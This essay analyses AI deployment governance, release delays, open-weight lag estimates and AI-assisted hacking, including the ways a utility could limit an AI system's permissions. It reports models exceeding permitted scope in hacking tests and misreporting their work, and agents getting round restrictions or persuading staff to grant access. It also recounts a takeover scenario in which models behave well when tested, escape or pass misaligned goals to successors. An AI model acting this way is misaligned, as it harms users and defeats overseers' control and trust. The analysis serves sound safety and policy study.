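Suppose a utility wants an AI system to draft switching orders for its dispatchers. It would first consider the context. Drafting switching orders is high-stakes in the Playbook's sense, because a mistake could do severe damage and spread through a complex system before anyone had time to respond. A system in the same control room that only summarised old maintenance reports would be much less dangerous. The utility would also have to consider its other software, because a second AI system that filtered the dispatchers' alarms might hide the first signs of trouble caused by a bad order. The utility should therefore test the two together.

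Next, the utility would ask which affordances the job needs. To draft an order, the system needs data on the state of the lines and on which equipment requires maintenance, and a simulator would help it test its plan. It doesn't need email, which would let it contact people outside the control room, or the ability to open cloud accounts, which might give it more computing power or wider access. The utility would leave those out even if they came with the product.

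Permissions would further limit what the system could do. It could read the state of a line but not change it, and could add a draft to the dispatchers' queue but not mark it as approved. If the same network connection carried both readings from the switches and commands to them, the system would have the affordance to operate a switch, and only the missing permission would stop it from doing so.

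After six good months, the utility might want to let the system issue low-risk orders by itself. Under the Playbook, the utility would have to reassess the job because the risks had changed, and weigh the time dispatchers would save against the loss of their review. It should also allow for a future system persuading a dispatcher to give it more access. For example, it could let only staff who don't work with the system change its permissions.

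Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues think no safeguards or benefits would be enough to justify using AI for some jobs, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For other jobs, the organisation that wants to use the system makes the decision, and a utility that ignores the advice faces no penalty.

They also expect their framework to become less effective over time. Limiting a system makes it less useful, so competition will push organisations to relax the limits. More capable systems may persuade people to grant them access or find a way around the restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in testing. The framework is strongest for a system that has no physical connection to what it might damage, and weakest where a single software setting separates reading from acting.

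### Where nobody outside can refuse

For each step, the table shows whether anyone outside the organisation taking it has the legal power to block it beforehand. A duty to publish a policy or report an accident doesn't count, although it may make a company more careful.

| Step | Company policy or advice | Law or government rule | Can an outsider refuse beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | OpenAI: safeguards for Critical models, and safety cases for research with agents. Anthropic: no pledge to pause without a significant lead | California: publish a framework and comply with it. EU: generally outside the AI Act | No |
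| Internal use | OpenAI: safety review and monitoring | California: assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state. EU: generally outside the AI Act | No |
| Release | OpenAI: safeguards for High and Critical models, with restricted access to some abilities | EU: evaluate models and reduce risks. California: publish a report. US government: asks to assess top models 30 days earlier | No |
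| Use as a medical device | – | FDA authorisation for the devices that need it | Yes, but many clinical tools are exempt |
| Use in weapons | Playbook: never give AI direct control of nuclear weapons | US Defense Department: senior review of many autonomous weapons | No; the department reviews its own weapons |
| Use in running a power grid | Playbook: limit context, affordances and permissions | EU: high-risk duties for safety components, once in effect. US states: no formal guidance as of August 2026 | Generally no |
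| More authority in the same job | Playbook: assess the job again | No general rule | Generally no |

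## What delaying release buys, and what it costs

A developer that doubts a model's safety can withhold it from the public. How much this helps depends partly on who would have used the model and how quickly. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to let an AI system order drugs, but a criminal can download a model and try it on a target the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and don't count on slow adoption to hold attackers back.

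Attackers are therefore an exception to the claim that slow adoption gives people time to prepare. They can also use an unreliable system, because one successful break-in in 100 attempts may still be worth the effort. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within nine days, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show how soon people with bad intentions try a new model, although they were not themselves attacks.

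### What still stands in an attacker's way

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even with advice, someone planning a biological attack would need materials, specialised equipment, and practical skills that people learn only by working in a laboratory.

AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. To test whether advice from models helps beginners do the physical work, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models from mid-2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Few people in either group completed the whole series of tasks, and those with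 the models did not do so significantly more often.

This is better evidence than a benchmark score or the earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues also registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. But so few people succeeded that a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show how much a 2026 model would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

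Computer attacks have fewer physical barriers, because a model that knows how to attack a network can often carry out the attack itself. AISI tests this ability on simulated corporate networks. Attacking one of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A long attempt cost about $46. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, get further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

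These networks contain deliberate weaknesses, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Nobody is defending them, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The results are therefore weak evidence about how it would do against a bank with security staff on duty overnight. They are more worrying for the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as poorly defended.

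Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembered code would not help an attacker break into a company's private software, which is a reason to read such scores with care.

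### Does attack or defence gain more?

A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to selected partners, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

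Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the company's improved methods for steering models and filtering out false reports, as well as the model itself. Defenders could also find serious flaws without an unreleased model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, had earlier found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly serious, equal to almost a fifth of the highly serious flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

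Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to do well in the long run, because they have done so before. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, yet fuzzers became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest online shops and search engines.

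But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to fix it and get users to install the update. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the update remains exposed. Working out an attack from a fix used to require rare expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox fixes, could build eight working attacks without human help. *Open-weight models*, a list of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 study with similar results for GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

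Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore depends on the defender. Mozilla has its own security engineers and can send an update to hundreds of millions of people. A hospital that runs old equipment may not be able to install updates, so a model that makes Firefox safer could make the hospital easier to attack.

### How many months a delay buys

Withholding a closed model protects people from attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Several organisations have estimated how long this takes by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

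Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best models in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months. This test was lenient, because it counted the open model as having caught up if it won in just 5 percent of comparisons that allowed for random error in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

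In May, the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026. The lags for GLM-5.2 in the table follow from those dates.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
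|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

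The estimates agree fairly well, considering that they come from different tests, but it is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and a shorter one since. For general ability, Epoch's estimate is slightly longer now than it was before 2026.

Delaying a closed model's release holds attackers back only until open-weight models match it. Suppose that happens six months after the developer finishes the closed model. If the developer holds the model back for two months, an attacker who wants that level of ability waits two months, but if the developer holds it back for a year, the attacker waits only six months and then uses the open-weight model. In both cases, the delay postpones only attacks that the closed model's safeguards would have failed to stop after release.

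Comparing Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 gives a rough check on the six-month figure. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic later tested both models on known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. So on this test, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders a head start of about six months.

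One benchmark can't establish that the two models are equally dangerous, and GLM-5.3 may have seen some of the flaws in training. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are risky. But Anthropic's result fits Epoch's separate estimate of six to seven months.

The true lag could be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that AI companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out some of the strongest closed systems. The lag may also depend on release, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (called distillation) only if they can use the stronger model. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, holding back a closed model slows them down too, and a delay gives more time than the table suggests.

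### Restriction or resilience

A six-month head start protects people only if somebody uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put most of their effort into resilience. They compare restricting AI with restricting nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, since the main methods for building it are well known.

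Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would have to keep growing. If a government delayed closed models, open-weight models would provide the same abilities a few months later. The government would then have to restrict those too, perhaps by licensing AI developers and controlling what researchers publish. They ask where supporters of restriction would stop.

They also cite earlier attempts to control software. The United States government restricted exports of encryption because criminals could use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations lifted most of these limits, and online shopping and banking now depend on encryption. The comparison is less useful for judging a short delay, because a company that holds a model back for three months while Mozilla fixes its browser only postpones the public's access to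 it.

Building resilience would mean rewarding people who report flaws in the software that schools and hospitals use, and paying experts to test those systems with AI. In biology, it would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI, and they keep working after an open-weight model catches up with the delayed one.

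Kapoor and Narayanan describe this plan's weakness themselves. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies and local bodies to work together, and they think the American government is bad at this. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically speed up computer attacks within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported at the time that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. Neither a delay nor a recommendation will make a hospital safer if it has no money to replace its old systems.

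The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Mozilla's fixes increased resilience, and it made many of them with a model the public couldn't use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time. They object to making restriction the main defence, because a discovery that made powerful models cheap to train would then leave everyone exposed at once.

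Restriction also makes more sense for some abilities than for others. Security engineers and criminals ask a model many of the same questions about software flaws, so refusing to answer hurts both. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, makes this distinction. The post suggests that biology will favour attackers more than computer security does, but that developers can refuse dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders.

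### The gap between secret and public AI

A company that delays a release usually keeps using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this can make a delay harmful. The author worries mainly about a takeover by a misaligned system and a seizure of power by a small group of people, and thinks both could begin with a model that nobody outside the company can use.

The argument starts with a model that helps a company's staff do AI research. The model contributes to a more capable successor, which contributes to the next. If the first model is misaligned, or loyal to only a few people, it may pass on its goals or loyalties. An earlier model may therefore have shaped the goals of a model powerful enough to take over before that model is ready for release.

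The author doubts that a safety check would catch the problem at that point. The model might behave well because it knew people were testing it, outmanoeuvre the officials deciding on its release, or escape. It would also be extremely useful, so the company and its government would face pressure from rivals to release it anyway. In the project's *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December the leaders of the company and the government are deferring to that successor, so a check before public release would come after the important decisions.

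Meanwhile, everyone outside the company would be using a weaker model. Independent researchers couldn't study the stronger one, and voters and politicians would underestimate what AI could do. When the company released the stronger model, people would have to adapt to a larger jump. The author thinks that giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides only some of the benefits of a full release, because the best way to find out what a model can do is to have a wide range of people use it.

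The author recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can do nearly all of AI research, the author proposes that companies release each one to the public before using it for their own research, which would reverse the usual order.

That proposal has an obvious drawback. Companies learn about a model by letting a few employees use it, which is how OpenAI found the faults in its model for long tasks. The author would prefer that companies learn from uses with lower stakes than AI research, but the public would then be among the first to encounter any faults that testing had missed.

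The author also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also learn from a released model. Release also helps rivals, who can distil the model or use it for their own research, and the author calls this possibly the biggest drawback. A company could limit this help to rivals by blocking the use of its public models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. The author calls the conclusion tentative and says it could easily change.

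The argument is stronger the more internal models speed up AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research work in August, which gives the author's fear some support, though people still supervised that work. If internal models save researchers some typing but don't change the pace of discovery, a gap of a few months between secret and public models is mostly a commercial matter.

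The break-in at Hugging Face happened a few weeks after the post appeared. It supports the claim that internal models deserve more attention, because rules on public release would not have stopped a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But releasing that model wouldn't have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's internal model caused direct harm, and California is now suing the company over it. This weakens the author's worry that making companies pay for harm would delay public release without affecting internal use, since the author assumed that internal use causes no direct harm.

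### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but decided not to release it. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds and reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

The model had faults, but it was also better at persisting when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against keeping the model within the limits users set.

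The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar problem. AISI tested it before release in simulated hacking exercises, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. It completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it went ahead after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's warning that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, so shelving its successor kept a worse version of the problem from users but didn't remove the problem.

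The decision was a sensible response to that danger. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done could cause trouble for millions of ordinary users, who, unlike attackers, would not look for an open-weight substitute. A delay can prevent that harm entirely, because the developer may fix the fault before anyone outside the company encounters it. But withholding a model does not protect anyone from what it does inside the company.

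After a training accident on 20 September involving a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI made a separate decision to pause work on its most capable models. While it lasted, the pause reduced the chance of another accident inside the company and kept the gap between internal and public models from growing. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this kind of pause, although OpenAI's lasted only 11 days.

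### Slowing development itself

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development. A general slowdown would give people more time at every step. It would also avoid the main drawback of delaying release, which is that companies keep building stronger models in private while the public waits.

Slowing development takes more cooperation than delaying release. One company can postpone its own release and keep its technical lead, but if it stops development, its rivals catch up. If the leading closed developers all stopped for six months while open-weight developers continued, the open-weight models could catch up, given their current lag, and defenders would lose the head start that let Mozilla fix Firefox first. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distilling closed models, they would slow down too, and defenders would lose less of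 that head start. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they rely on distillation.

Governments could require everyone to slow down, but that would be the kind of growing restriction Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. It would have to include China and cover development in private, which is much harder to observe than a public release. A slowdown would also postpone useful products and better tools for defence.

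*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delaying release could be worthwhile if it makes a later delay of internal use or development more likely. It asks people who support release delays for this reason to say so openly, because a release delay that leads to neither would have the opposite effect from the one they want.

### When a delay does more harm than good

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a delay 70 percent of a model's expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability) would come after release and 30 percent before. If a delay prevented three quarters of the harm after release and left the harm before release unchanged, total expected harm would fall by three quarters of 70 percent, or 52.5 percent.

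If only 30 percent of the harm would come after release, the same delay reduces total harm by 22.5 percent. It still reduces post-release harm by 75 percent, but that harm is a smaller share of the total.

Now suppose the delay also doubles the harm before release, for example because the company relies on the model for longer in private and outsiders have less chance to notice its faults. If 70 percent of the harm would have come after release, total harm still falls, by 22.5 percent. If only 30 percent would have, total harm rises by 47.5 percent.

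The general formula uses three inputs:

- *r* is the share of expected harm that would come after release if there were no delay.
- *s* is the share of that harm the delay prevents.
- *m* is the number by which the delay multiplies the harm before release. It is 1 if the delay makes no difference and 2 if the harm doubles.

If the total harm without a delay is 1, the total with a delay is

*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*m*.

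The table shows the change in total harm when *s* is 75 percent. The last column shows the change if the company also slows internal use and so halves the harm before release.

| Share of harm after release (*r*) | Earlier harm unchanged (*m* = 1) | Earlier harm doubled (*m* = 2) | Earlier harm halved (*m* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −52.5% | −22.5% | −67.5% |
| 30% | −22.5% | +47.5% | −57.5% |

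Suppose a share *r* of the total harm would come after release, and a delay prevents a fraction *s* of that later harm but multiplies the earlier harm by *m*. The delay reduces total harm whenever *rs* is greater than (1 − *r*)(*m* − 1). If it prevents three quarters of the later harm but doubles the earlier harm, it helps only when more than about 57 percent of the harm would have come after release. If 30 percent would have, and the delay still prevents three quarters of it, total harm rises once the delay increases the earlier harm by more than about a third.

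Nobody knows the value of any of the three inputs. People disagree about *r* because they fear different things. People who worry most about criminals with open access to hacking tools will think *r* is high, while those who worry about a takeover that begins inside an AI company will think it's low. The incidents of 2026 can't settle the disagreement because the damage was small and *r* may depend mostly on disasters that haven't happened.

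*s* depends on how people use the extra time. If a developer repairs a fault that would have hurt its users, *s* could be high. If the danger comes from attackers, and hospitals are no better protected when an open-weight model catches up, the delay has only postponed the harm. Delaying a model that defenders need could even make *s* negative.

There is some evidence that *m* can be greater than 1, because companies run models internally without all the safeguards of their public products, and a longer delay gives those models more time to cause an accident. But *m* also depends on a company's other decisions. OpenAI's new monitors and its automatic stop for research jobs should lower the harm before release even if it releases nothing.

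As the delay gets longer, *s* against attackers should stop rising once an open-weight model has caught up, which currently takes perhaps six months. But *m* can keep rising for as long as the company uses the model privately. A long delay is therefore harder to justify than a short one, unless the company also limits its own use of the model.
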